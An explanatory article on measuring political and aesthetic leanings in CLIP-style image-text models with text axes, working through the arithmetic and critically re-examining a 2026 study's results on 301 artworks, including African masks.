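# Measuring political and aesthetic bias in CLIP-style models with text axes and artworks

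## What CLIP-style models are and what is being asked of them

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Developers train them together so that an image and its caption get similar lists. The group is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenCLIP is an open-source counterpart whose best-known versions were trained on image collections published by the non-profit LAION. SigLIP is Google's family of CLIP-style models.

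Since pictures and words are turned into the same kind of list of numbers, a researcher can type a phrase and measure how close every artwork in a collection lies to it. Art historians and computer scientists use this to study whether a model associates some art with being political, colonial, subversive or valuable, and whether other models treat the same art differently. Interpreting the results requires knowing what "close" means and where the closeness comes from.

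### Two encoders and one space

The network for pictures is called the image encoder, and the network for words is called the text encoder. In most current versions, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them together. The text encoder is also a transformer, related to the networks behind chatbots. Each encoder produces an embedding, a vector of fixed length. In the six models that Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) compared in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, that length ranges from 640 to 2,048 numbers.

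Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a painting of a harbour gets the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the text "boats in a harbour" gets (0.6, 0.8), and the text "portrait of a bishop" gets (−0.6, 0.8). Drawn as arrows from a common starting point, all three have length 1. For arrows of length 1, the cosine of the angle between two of them is what you get by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up:

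- painting and "boats in a harbour": 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees
- painting and "portrait of a bishop": 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, a right angle

This is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the arrows don't have length 1, we divide the result by the product of their lengths so that only direction matters. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

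A single cosine of 0.25 means little on its own, so it is more useful to compare several texts for one image, or several images for one text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, classified photographs this way. They embedded the name of each category and gave each photograph the name whose embedding was closest to its own.

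### Training on captions

To get embeddings like these, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders to match images with their texts. Each training batch of N pairs gives N × N possible image-text combinations, of which N are the real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

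The formula that scores the encoders' mistakes, and that training drives down, is the loss. CLIP's contrastive loss compares each pair with all the others in the batch. For one image, it multiplies the cosine similarity to each text by a factor t, takes the exponential of each result, and computes the share of the total that belongs to the right caption:

share = exp(t × s_right) / sum of exp(t × s) over all texts in the batch

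The loss for that image is the negative logarithm of this share. Training also computes the same loss for each text against all images, and averages the two. In a batch with just two texts, suppose the right caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20. With t = 10, the right caption gets 73% of the total. Adding 0.10 to both similarities leaves it at 73%, because for a given t the share depends only on the gap between them. The model learns t during training, up to a cap of 100, and at 100 the same gap gives the right caption more than 99.99%. Small differences in cosine similarity can therefore be large by the standard the model was trained on.

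SigLIP uses a different loss, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). It treats each of the N × N pairings as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the image and text belong together. The loss passes t × s + b, where b is a second learned number, through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A real pair should come out near 1 and a wrong pair near 0. The other captions in the batch don't affect a pair's result. Adding 0.10 to every similarity therefore changes this loss, unless b shifts to compensate. Nearly all pairings in a batch are wrong, so Zhai and colleagues started b at −10 and t at 10, which gives a pair with a similarity of 0.30 an initial value below 0.001.

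People often describe this as a different architecture. Boisnard (2026), whose *Ethology of Latent Spaces* is the main published study of political categories in these models, writes of "a pairwise learning architecture rather than a contrastive one" and uses it to explain some of SigLIP's results. But architecture means the layout of the networks, and Zhai and colleagues used a vision transformer for images and a transformer for text, just as CLIP's larger versions do. What is pairwise is the loss, and the loss has done its work by the time anyone embeds a painting. (The released models do differ in smaller details, such as how they condense the patches of an image into one vector.)

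Zhai and colleagues also trained a version with CLIP's loss on SigLIP's own data, which allows the losses to be compared on the same data. SigLIP did better with batches below about 32,000 pairs, and the gap shrank as batches grew. They measured accuracy at naming what is in photographs, so models trained with the two losses might still arrange paintings differently. But the result doesn't support the idea that SigLIP handles images in a fundamentally different way. OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP also learned from different data, which could just as easily explain a difference between them.

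### Why an artwork can lie near "political"

Both losses train the model to match a picture with the text that appeared next to it on the web, whether or not that text describes what the picture shows. If reviewers often describe an abstract canvas as a protest against a war, while a painting of street fighting mostly appears in shops as "wall art, 60 × 90 cm", the canvas may well lie nearer to "political" than the painting after training. This can happen even if the encoder was not trained on these exact works, because what it learned from similar-looking images carries over. Boisnard likewise argues that captions can "politicize" an image whatever its visual content.

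In *There Is a Digital Art History*, Impett and Offert (2023) took 10,000 street-level photographs of Paris at regular intervals and measured how close each lay to "A photo of Paris" in CLIP. Although every picture was a photo of Paris, the similarities were high in the centre, especially around landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and much lower towards the edge of the city. This is about what one would expect if CLIP had learned which pictures people label "Paris".

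Their search for "rhythm" in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York returned sheet music, album covers, photographs of audio equipment, prints with regular patterns, and images containing letters from the word itself. These results illustrate another problem, which is that an artwork can be close to a word for several unrelated reasons, and cosine similarity does not distinguish between them.

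*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's CLIP models on 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. A commonly used version, ViT-L/14, ranked the right summary first for 79% of the works but picked the right style from a list for only 40%. Many of the style errors were between neighbours such as Baroque and Rococo. The summaries named subjects and periods as well as styles, which made the first task easier, but the drop is still large. Labels such as "politically engaged" may be harder for the models than "Baroque", because they are less closely tied to anything visible.

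### From a search word to a question about bias

Impett and Offert also took an early step towards this literature's method when they charted 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago by their similarity to "naked" and to "nude", two words that art historians have long argued over. Most images fell close to a diagonal line, because images similar to one word tended to be similar to the other. The interesting results were the small deviations from this line. A reclining odalisque by Jules Joseph Lefebvre leaned towards "nude", while classical male statues leaned towards "naked", although the art historian Kenneth Clark had counted such work among the finest nudes in art.

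Boisnard used a more openly political pair of descriptions, "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged", to test three models on 301 artworks. SigLIP placed 59.4% of the works on the political side and OpenCLIP 4%. Results like these prompt talk of bias, a word with several meanings in this field. For now, it can mean just a consistent leaning in how a model places artworks, without implying that the model holds opinions. The question is whether a model's arrangement of pictures and words places certain kinds of art closer to certain descriptions, and whether other models do the same.

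### Where these models are used

The answer matters most where people already rely on the arrangement, such as in museums. *GovScape* (2025), a paper on searching government documents, describes search as turning the query into a vector and then finding the items with the most similar vectors. According to *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026), this appeals to museums and archives because they can search a collection with patchy catalogue records without anyone describing it by hand. CLIP is less reliable on old photographs because printing dots, damage and microfilm copying make them unlike the web images it learned from. The paper cites one project in which further training on archive material raised the share of searches that returned the right picture first from 15% to 68%.

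Cope's *Shared vector embeddings updates* (2026) reports that SFO Museum, at San Francisco's airport, has published SigLIP 2 embeddings of its own images and made them for two other museums' collections, which lets software look for similar objects across institutions. Nasjonalmuseet's *How semantic search works in the collection* explains that Norway's National Museum instead has a language model write a description of each image and then searches embeddings of the descriptions, so the results for "protest" depend on what the model wrote.

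CLIP-style models are also used, less visibly, to filter training data, which is relevant to the word "valuable". The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images for attractiveness. It works from CLIP embeddings, as *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) notes. LAION used it to select images on which Stability AI trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality".

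That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 177 images in the whole set reached 6.5, and an even spread would have put four or five of them in that department. The lower cut-off of 6 provides stronger evidence. Of the 3,284 images that reached it, an even spread would have put about 80 in the department, but there were still none. Greek and Roman art did almost as badly, though, with 7 out of 30,011. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may favour flat, figurative pictures, which would lower the scores of both vases and masks.

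CLIP-style encoders also serve as parts of larger systems. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, use a version of SigLIP 2's image encoder that was trained further (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) joined 70 image encoders to each of three small language models and ranked the 210 combinations. SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP families took most of the top places, and OpenAI's original CLIP came 25th at best. These systems keep the image encoder but leave out its matching text encoder, so a leaning found in SigLIP 2 is only a reason to test Qwen3-VL.

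### Which models are current

Boisnard's three models date from 2021 to 2023. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps its predecessor's architecture so that users can swap in the new weights. It also keeps the sigmoid loss and adds other training tasks, including writing captions and filling in hidden parts of an image.

The newest search models have moved further from the original design. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) traces this shift from CLIP and SigLIP to embedding models built on language models that accept images. A prominent example is Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*. It processes pictures and texts with the same language model and produces vectors of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the model's size. Google followed with Gemini Embedding 2, which Choi and Duerig (2026)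 announced in *Gemini Embedding 2*, and an open model that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *EmbeddingGemma 2*. Both also put sound and video in the same space. Qwen3-VL-Embedding led MMEB-v2, a standard test for such models, in January 2026 with a score of 77.8. By August, Zhou, Mei and colleagues (2026) had reported 80.6 for a model from Tencent in *WeMM-Embedding*.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding has no separate text encoder trained to match an image encoder, so strictly speaking it is not a CLIP-style model. But it was trained with a contrastive loss and compares vectors by cosine similarity, so a researcher can test it with the same pairs of opposed descriptions. Bux and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, using plain grey 3D shapes instead of artworks. Every input to Qwen3-VL-Embedding also comes with a written instruction, which the researcher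 has to choose. The default is "Represent the user's input", and a different instruction could change where the artworks fall on the text axes.

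## Calculating where an image falls on a text axis

A text axis is the direction in a model's vector space that runs from one description to an opposing one. The two descriptions are its poles, and a picture can be placed on the axis with simple arithmetic. On the axis Boisnard used, the left-hand pole is "apolitical neutral" and the right-hand pole is "political engaged". Left and right here refer only to the order in which the researcher wrote the phrases, not to political positions.

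### From three embeddings to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Put both phrases through the text encoder.
2. Put the artwork through the image encoder.
3. Divide each of the three vectors by its own length, so that all have length 1.
4. Multiply the image vector with each text vector, number by number, and add up. This gives two cosine similarities.
5. Subtract the left-hand one from the right-hand one.

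The result is the axis score:

axis score = cos(image, right-hand pole) − cos(image, left-hand pole)

An image with a positive score lies closer to the right-hand pole, and one with a negative score lies closer to the left-hand pole. Percentages like Boisnard's 59.4% come from counting the works on each side of zero, a rule we can call the zero cut-off.

Take the harbour painting from earlier, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and put "portrait of a bishop" on the left and "boats in a harbour" on the right. The two cosines were 0 and 0.96, so the axis score is 0.96. We get the same number by subtracting the texts first. The difference between them is (0.6, 0.8) − (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 0), and multiplying the painting by that gives 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.96. This works for any vectors, because

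image · right − image · left = image · (right − left)

where the dot stands for the multiplying and adding in step 4 (the dot product). The axis is therefore a single arrow, and the score measures how far the image reaches along it. Both texts had 0.8 as their second number, and the subtraction removed it. Whatever the two poles have in common drops out of the score in the same way.

Some researchers, including Bux and colleagues, also divide by the length of the arrow. For text vectors of length 1, that length is √(2 − 2 × cos(left, right)), because the dot product of right − left with itself is 1 + 1 minus twice the dot product of left and right. The bishop and the harbour have a cosine of 0.28, so the arrow has length √1.44 = 1.2, and the score becomes 0.96 / 1.2 = 0.8. Boisnard describes the method as a projection onto the axis, which would normally include the division, but the published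 scores are plain differences between cosines.

Within one axis and one model, dividing by the distance between the poles doesn't change the order of the artworks or which side of zero they fall on, because it divides every score by the same positive number. It does affect comparisons between axes. If two poles have a cosine of 0.5, they are exactly 1 apart, and the scores on that axis stay the same. If the cosine is 0.9, the poles are only about 0.45 apart, so dividing more than doubles every score. A researcher could therefore get different answers from the two versions when asking which of five axes spreads a collection out most.

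Step 3, scaling the vectors, is easy to forget. The encoders in OpenAI's public *CLIP* code return vectors of varying length, and the example code scales them afterwards. Without scaling, the length of the image vector multiplies the score. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that this length tends to grow with the technical quality of a photograph and also varies with the subject. That is useful for rating photographs, but it would be a nuisance on a political axis, because a sharp reproduction of a painting could score further from zero than a blurred one.

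### Two African masks on the political axis

Boisnard published both cosines for 15 pictures of African masks in OpenAI's CLIP, so anyone can recalculate the axis scores. Mask 5 has a cosine of 0.1515 with "apolitical neutral" and 0.1237 with "political engaged". Subtracting the first from the second gives a score of −0.0279, calculated before rounding. For mask 1, the cosines are 0.1392 and 0.1365, and the score is −0.0027. Both masks fall on the apolitical side, but mask 5 is about ten times as far from zero. Boisnard contrasts their position in CLIP with their position in SigLIP.

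Mask 12 shows why a single cosine is not enough to place an image on the axis. Of the 15 masks, it has the highest cosine with "political engaged" (0.1523), so a search for that phrase would return it first. But it also has the highest cosine with "apolitical neutral" (0.1661). Its axis score is therefore −0.0138, which ranks it sixth, behind several masks that the same search would have placed well below it.

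Differences of two or three hundredths are not negligible for CLIP. In OpenAI's example, it has to name what a small photograph shows, and it gives "snake" 65.31% and "turtle" 12.29%. Working backwards from the percentages, the two words are only about 0.017 apart in cosine similarity. By this yardstick mask 5 has a clear preference between the two phrases and mask 1 barely has one. (Whether either phrase is any good as a description of a mask is another matter.)

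Mask 1's score is so small that failing to scale the text vectors could move it to the other side of the axis. Suppose the raw vector for "political engaged" were 3% longer than the one for "apolitical neutral", and the researcher subtracted them without scaling. The value for "political engaged" would rise from 0.1365 to 0.1406, and mask 1 would switch to the political side.

### Percentages and ratios

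Some tools turn the two cosines into a percentage. One is CLIP-IQA, a method of rating photographs that Wang, Chan and Loy (2022) introduced in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*. It compares a photograph with "Good photo." and "Bad photo." They used a pair because one phrase alone is ambiguous. "A rich image" might be full of detail or might show wealth, and pairing it with an opposite narrows the meaning. They also tried pairs such as "Happy photo." and "Sad photo.", which are much closer to what art historians want to measure.

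CLIP-IQA's score is the share-of-the-total formula from CLIP's loss, known as softmax, with just two texts in it:

share of right-hand pole = exp(t × s_right) / (exp(t × s_right) + exp(t × s_left))

Here s_right and s_left are the cosines with the two poles, and t is the same factor as in the loss. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(t × s_right) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−t × axis score)). So for a given t, the percentage depends only on the axis score. A score of zero becomes 50%, and the images stay in the same order.

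The formula that Wang and colleagues print has no t, which amounts to setting it to 1. Both masks then come out at almost 50%. Working code is different. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clipiqa_arch*, a re-implementation of CLIP-IQA, applies softmax to the model's own outputs, and OpenAI's documentation describes those as cosine similarities times 100. With t = 100, the two masks look very different from each other:

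| | Mask 5 | Mask 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with "apolitical neutral" | 0.1515 | 0.1392 |
| Cosine with "political engaged" | 0.1237 | 0.1365 |
| Axis score | −0.0279 | −0.0027 |
| Softmax share of "political engaged", t = 1 | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| Softmax share of "political engaged", t = 100 | 6% | 43% |
| Right-hand cosine divided by left-hand cosine | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The 6% shows how well the phrase for a politically engaged work fits mask 5 relative to the other phrase, not the probability that mask 5 is such a work. The two percentages must add up to 100% even if neither phrase fits, so a photograph of a teapot would also get a percentage for each phrase.

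The percentages also depend on t, a setting unrelated to the artwork. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that t ended at exactly 100, the cap, in every CLIP model it covered. But final values ranged from 57 to 92 in the series of CLIP models trained on much smaller datasets for *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026). With mask 5's cosines unchanged, t = 57 would give "political engaged" 17% and t = 92 would give it 7%. For SigLIP, the two-way softmax is an odd choice anyway, because the model's loss scores each image-caption pair separately.

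Softmax stretches the scale around zero and flattens it further out. At t = 100, moving from an axis score of 0 to −0.05 cuts the right-hand pole's share from 50% to 0.7%, while moving from −0.05 to −0.10 cuts it from 0.7% to less than 0.01%. This can reverse a comparison between groups. If two works score 0 and −0.10, and two others both score −0.03, the first pair has the lower average axis score (−0.05 against −0.03) but the higher average share (25% against under 5%). Anyone comparing groups, such as African and European works, should therefore average the axis scores, or at least check that both averages rank the groups in the same order.

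IQA-PyTorch also averages percentages, though for a different purpose. It calculates a percentage for each of five pairs of phrases, including "Sharp image" and "blurry image", and takes the mean. Each percentage stays between 0% and 100%, however far the image's axis score is from zero, so one extreme pair has less influence than it would in an average of axis scores.

The last row of the table divides one cosine by the other. This ratio is easy to put into words, since we can say that mask 5 is 18% less similar to "political engaged" than to "apolitical neutral". But the percentage depends on how high the cosines are. The same gap of 0.0279 would be a difference of about 9% if the left-hand cosine were 0.30. The ratio can also change the order of the images, which softmax can't. Mask 6 has a lower axis score than mask 13 (−0.0214 against −0.0207) but a higher ratio (0.865 against 0.846),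 because both of its cosines are higher. Cosines can also be zero or negative, and the harbour painting has no ratio because its left-hand cosine was 0.

The plain difference avoids these problems, but like the softmax share, it doesn't show how high the two cosines are. It makes sense to publish both cosines next to the score, as Boisnard did for the masks.

### From word analogies to pictures

Text axes predate CLIP and come from work on word embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns from how words appear together in large bodies of text. Boisnard credits Mikolov and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that differences between such vectors can carry meaning. The difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", so king − man + woman lands near "queen". This analogy adds the difference between two words to a third word to find a fourth.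 Later researchers used such differences as axes and measured where other words fell along them.

Three papers from 2018 did this for large sets of words. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) built axes such as rich–poor, man–woman and liberal–conservative, and compared the positions of words on them with survey answers. It then used historical text to trace how associations with gender and class changed in the United States over the 20th century. Its aim is similar to that of the work on art, because it studies the culture that produced the text.

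Grand and colleagues' paper, *Semantic projection* (2018), focused more on ordinary knowledge, using axes to recover what people know about animals, cities and other categories. One axis measured danger, with "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at one end and "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at the other.

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) turned the method into a general tool called SemAxis, with 732 ready-made axes. They took pairs of opposites from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and had crowd workers confirm that the words were opposites. An axis made from only two words is sensitive to the choice of words, so they added each word's nearest neighbours and averaged the vectors at each end. The SemAxis score is the cosine between a word's vector and the arrow connecting the two averages. For an image vector and two text vectors, all of length 1, this cosine equals the axis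 score divided by the length of the arrow, which is how Bux and colleagues calculate it.

A text axis can misplace even words. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) found that a wealth axis rated "tights" and "stockings" too high, and a size axis rated bees and ants as too big. To reduce such errors, they adjusted the direction of the axis using human ratings of some of the words. This is feasible for the size of animals, where people broadly agree, but harder for political engagement in art. They also point out that in social science the raters may have biases of their own.

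CLIP made it possible to place images on a text axis. After Wang and colleagues did this for photographs, Liu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) built the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin's five formal oppositions into *M-ArtAgent*, a system that judges whether one artist influenced another. The first opposition is linear versus painterly, and another is closed versus open form. For each opposition, they subtract one pole's text vector from the other's. They then make the five resulting vectors perpendicular to each other with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which keeps the first vector's direction and removes from each later vector whatever overlaps with the earlier ones.

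This stops two axes from measuring the same thing twice, but a painting's position on the fifth axis is then no longer the difference between its cosines to that axis's two poles. The position also depends on the order in which the researcher listed the oppositions. Boisnard does not apply this step to the five political and aesthetic axes, so each is easier to interpret on its own, but two of them may agree just because they point in similar directions.

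In the older studies, the axis and the items on it were all words, and a single training process had produced them. With CLIP, the items are images, so the method also relies on text and image embeddings moving in roughly parallel directions for the same concept, as Bux and colleagues note. For example, replacing a neutral picture with an engaged one should move the image vector in about the same direction as the text vector moves when "political engaged" replaces "apolitical neutral".

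CLIP's training gives this some support, because its loss depends on the differences between a picture's cosine similarities with different texts. But those texts are captions people write, and hardly anyone captions a picture "apolitical neutral". The model has to place the phrase using related wording, so the direction between the poles may partly reflect differences in language that no picture shows. That direction can also match features of a picture that have little to do with the concept, as the search for "rhythm" did.

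Using zero as the cut-off also assumes that the scores are not all shifted towards one side. A collection's average axis score equals the dot product of its average image vector with the arrow, and the method does not force this average to be zero. If all images in a model, whatever they show, share a component that points slightly towards "political engaged", every artwork's score shifts in that direction by the same amount, and many works may land on the political side for that reason alone. This shift, called the offset, leaves the order of the works unchanged but can drastically change the percentage on each side.

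### The naked and the nude

The plot of "naked" and "nude" by Impett and Offert, described earlier, shows the subtraction as a picture. Images that are more "nude" than "naked" lie above the diagonal and the others below it. If the diagonal is the line on which both cosines are equal, an image's height above or below it is its axis score, with "naked" as the left-hand pole. (The shortest distance to the line is the score divided by √2.)

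Another option is to draw the line through the middle of the cloud of points. If the whole collection leans a little towards "nude", the two lines differ, and an image between them is more "nude" than "naked" but less so than most of the collection. Impett and Offert's "imaginary diagonal line" could be either. For a question about the collection, such as which works stand out, the line through the middle is usually better because it removes the collection's overall lean.

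Cosines with supposed opposites rise and fall together, as those with near-synonyms do. Across Boisnard's 15 masks, the cosines with "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged" have a correlation of about 0.8. Much of what a single cosine measures is evidently shared by both phrases, and the axis score is what remains after subtracting this shared part.

Ferdinand Hodler's painting *Day (Truth)* falls clearly on the "naked" side. A copy of the Aphrodite of Knidos, one of the most famous nudes of antiquity, does too, which is more surprising. The copy is a sculpture, like the male statues, and Impett and Offert suggest that the difference between "naked" and "nude" depends partly on medium.

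The image furthest along the diagonal is Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's bare torso, which is the closest in the collection to both "naked" and "nude". On the text axis, a work very close to both words can score about zero, the same as a landscape unrelated to either. The same is true of the political axis, where a work that scores near zero may fit both descriptions or neither.

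Bux and colleagues tested the benefit of subtracting the opposite adjective by ranking their grey 3D shapes in six models, first with pairs of adjectives and then with one adjective from each pair. Dropping the opposite lowered the average rank correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.27 for descriptions of style, such as elegant–messy, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.21 for pairs that have no bearing on a grey shape, such as loud–quiet. With single adjectives, the models' rankings therefore agreed almost as well on which chairs were "loud" as on which were "elegant". Bux and colleagues attributed this to a component that nearly all word vectors share and that subtracting the opposite removes.

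## The comparison of three models on 301 artworks

The political axis and the mask scores above come from *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, which Philippe Boisnard of the University of Paris 8 published in February 2026. Latent space is another term for a model's vector space, and ethology is the study of animal behaviour. Boisnard similarly studies models from the outside, by observing how each arranges the same artworks. He argues that a model's space has a political structure before anyone uses it, and that this structure differs between models. He disagrees with the artist Grégory Chatonsky, who described latent space as a kind of commons whose politics stays undecided.

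### The artworks and the models

According to the paper, the collection has 301 works from the 15th to the 20th century. The artists in the paper's result tables range from Michelangelo, Rembrandt and Vermeer to Edward Hopper and Francis Bacon. Many are European modernists, such as Picasso, Ernst Ludwig Kirchner and Otto Dix. The collection also includes neon works by the conceptual artist Joseph Kosuth, photographs by Larry Clark and 15 pictures of African masks.

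The first model is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that splits images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The second is OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. The third is the large version of SigLIP, trained on Google's private WebLI dataset.

OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP differ mostly in their training data. Their architecture and loss are essentially the same, so these can't explain much of any difference between the two models. SigLIP differs from both in its training data and its loss.

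### Results on each axis

Boisnard starts with what a picture looks like (light or shadow), then what it shows (buildings and landscapes, or bodies and faces), and ends with ideas. The first test of ideas uses the two political phrases, and the second uses five axes whose poles are lists of words. The table shows the percentage of works each model places on the side of the right-hand pole.

| Left-hand pole | Right-hand pole | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
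|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep shadow | bright luminosity | 97.7% | – | 77.2% |
| building, landscape | human body, face | 59.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% |
| apolitical neutral | political engaged | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| aesthetic, decorative, formal, timeless, universal | colonialism, domination, exoticism, exploitation, otherness | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| museum, canon, heritage, masterpiece, tradition | subversion, protest, transgression, critique, resistance | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
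| ideal body, beauty, proportion, harmony, anatomy | violence, deformation, suffering, sexuality, trauma | 87.8% | 59.7% | – |
| order, stability, harmony, balance, tradition, continuity | power, domination, oppression, control, authority, hierarchy | 23–30% | 23–30% | 23–30% |

For the last axis, Boisnard reports only a range, with all three models placing about 70–77% of the works on the side of order. On the ideal body axis, Boisnard calls OpenCLIP's 59.7% intermediate, so SigLIP's share must be lower. Another axis contrasts explicit violence (war, weapons, conflicts, protest) with implicit power, social tension, alienation, oppression and inequality, but the paper doesn't discuss its results.

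The percentages come from 303 pictures, not 301. One figure has "N = 303" in its title. A result of 33.3% is possible with 303 works (101 of them) but not with 301, where 100 works would be 33.2% and 101 would be 33.6%. All 16 exact percentages in the table match a whole number of works out of 303, and only two match one out of 301.

Duplicates may explain the gap. A Rembrandt self-portrait appears under two file names that differ only by a final "1", and its score is the same under both. Dix's "Street Chaos" and "Chaos dans la rue" appear to be the same painting under English and French titles. Their political scores in OpenAI CLIP differ by 0.008, so if they are the same painting, the files must be different reproductions.

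The two surplus files barely change any percentage, but readers can't identify some of the works, which is a bigger problem. The lists of highest and lowest scores include an "abstract image", an "unnamed image" and a file called "sddefault", a standard YouTube name for a video thumbnail. The text also doesn't always match the tables. It gives Dix a top score of +0.027 and Kirchner 0.023, while in the table Kirchner leads with +0.0272 and Dix reaches +0.0220.

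### Neon signs and missing bodies

In OpenAI CLIP, only seven works fall on the "deep shadow" side, although the collection includes works by Rembrandt and Georges de La Tour, who painted candlelit scenes. An offset towards "bright luminosity" would produce this result.

OpenAI CLIP ranks four of Kosuth's neon works among the ten brightest, including the top two, with scores of 0.129 and 0.121. None is in the top ten for OpenCLIP or SigLIP, and Boisnard marks them as outliers in a plot comparing the models. The neons spell out words, and the models may be responding to the words as well as the light. SigLIP's third-brightest work is one of Rembrandt's two anatomy lessons, both of which are mostly dark.

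The axis from buildings and landscapes to bodies and faces should be easier, since it concerns what a picture shows. Yet SigLIP places only 21 works on the body side. According to Boisnard, its highest scores go to academic or naturalistic nudes by artists such as Degas and Otto Müller, and they reach only +0.032. The distorted bodies of Egon Schiele, Bacon and Hans Bellmer are not among its top works. The other two models rank such works much higher. Bacon has four works in OpenCLIP's top ten, and an African mask comes second at +0.176. SigLIP even places Vermeer's *The Wine Glass* and Hopper's *New York Movie* on the landscape side, though both contain people. Boisnard explains that the room affects the score more than the figures do.

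Boisnard concludes that SigLIP is biased towards realistic bodies, and attributes this to captions. If people caption modern paintings as "expressionism" or "modern art" instead of "human body", a model is less likely to learn to connect those paintings with bodies. This is plausible, but OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP also learned from captions on the web. Captions would explain the difference only if those in SigLIP's training set, WebLI, label modern paintings as bodies less often than theirs do. WebLI isn't public, so outside researchers can't check this.

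### Which art counts as political

In OpenAI CLIP, the ten works with the highest scores for "political engaged" are by Kirchner, Clark, Dix, Kosuth and the Italian Futurist Luigi Russolo. Boisnard takes this to mean that the model connects politics with the avant-garde, and so with the way museums and critics write about art. Some of Gauguin's paintings also fall on the engaged side, as do Cubist works in which Picasso borrowed from African masks, but the masks themselves do not.

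OpenCLIP's top ten includes two pictures by Schiele, two photographs by Clark, a Kirchner and two Gauguins. Boisnard sees nudity, transgression and life on the margins in this selection. SigLIP's top ten has four African masks, four Picassos, Ludwig Meidner's *Apocalypse* and a Russolo.

The top-ten lists for OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP are more alike than one would expect from the figures of 33.3% and 4%. Clark, Kirchner and Russolo made seven of the ten works in OpenAI CLIP's list, and all three also appear in OpenCLIP's. This overlap makes it hard to interpret one list as reflecting the taste of museums and the other as reflecting an interest in transgressive bodies.

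Russolo is in all three top-ten lists, which is striking because Boisnard argues that an uninformed viewer would notice the war in Dix's pictures but see Russolo's simply as modern art. The models may have picked up the political associations of Futurism from captions, or they may be responding to something visible, such as crowded, jagged compositions, but three top-ten lists aren't enough evidence to tell which.

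In OpenCLIP, the highest political score is only +0.019, while the ten lowest run from −0.10 to −0.15. In OpenAI CLIP the scores run from −0.032 to +0.027, and in SigLIP from −0.039 to +0.052. OpenCLIP's 4% may therefore come more from its offset than from which art it scores as political.

OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP differ by 29 points on this axis, more than the 26 points between OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP, so SigLIP also doesn't stand out from the other two in the percentages. OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP share their architecture and loss, so a gap of this size can occur without a difference in either.

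### The African masks

The masks are Boisnard's most prominent example. In SigLIP, two masks have the highest political scores, +0.052 and +0.050, and two others rank fourth and ninth. Masks make up 15 of the 303 works, so a random ranking would put an average of about 0.5 masks in the top ten.

In OpenAI CLIP, all 15 masks fall on the apolitical side. If they had followed the rest of the collection, about five would have been on the engaged side. Boisnard quotes −0.028 for the whole group, but that is the score of mask 5, the lowest of the 15. Their average is −0.015, and mask 7, at −0.001, is practically neutral.

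For SigLIP, Boisnard prints only the ten highest and ten lowest scores. These show that SigLIP places four of the 15 masks very close to political engagement, but the other 11 could lie almost anywhere between the two groups. It would be useful to see the scores for all 15, as we can for OpenAI CLIP.

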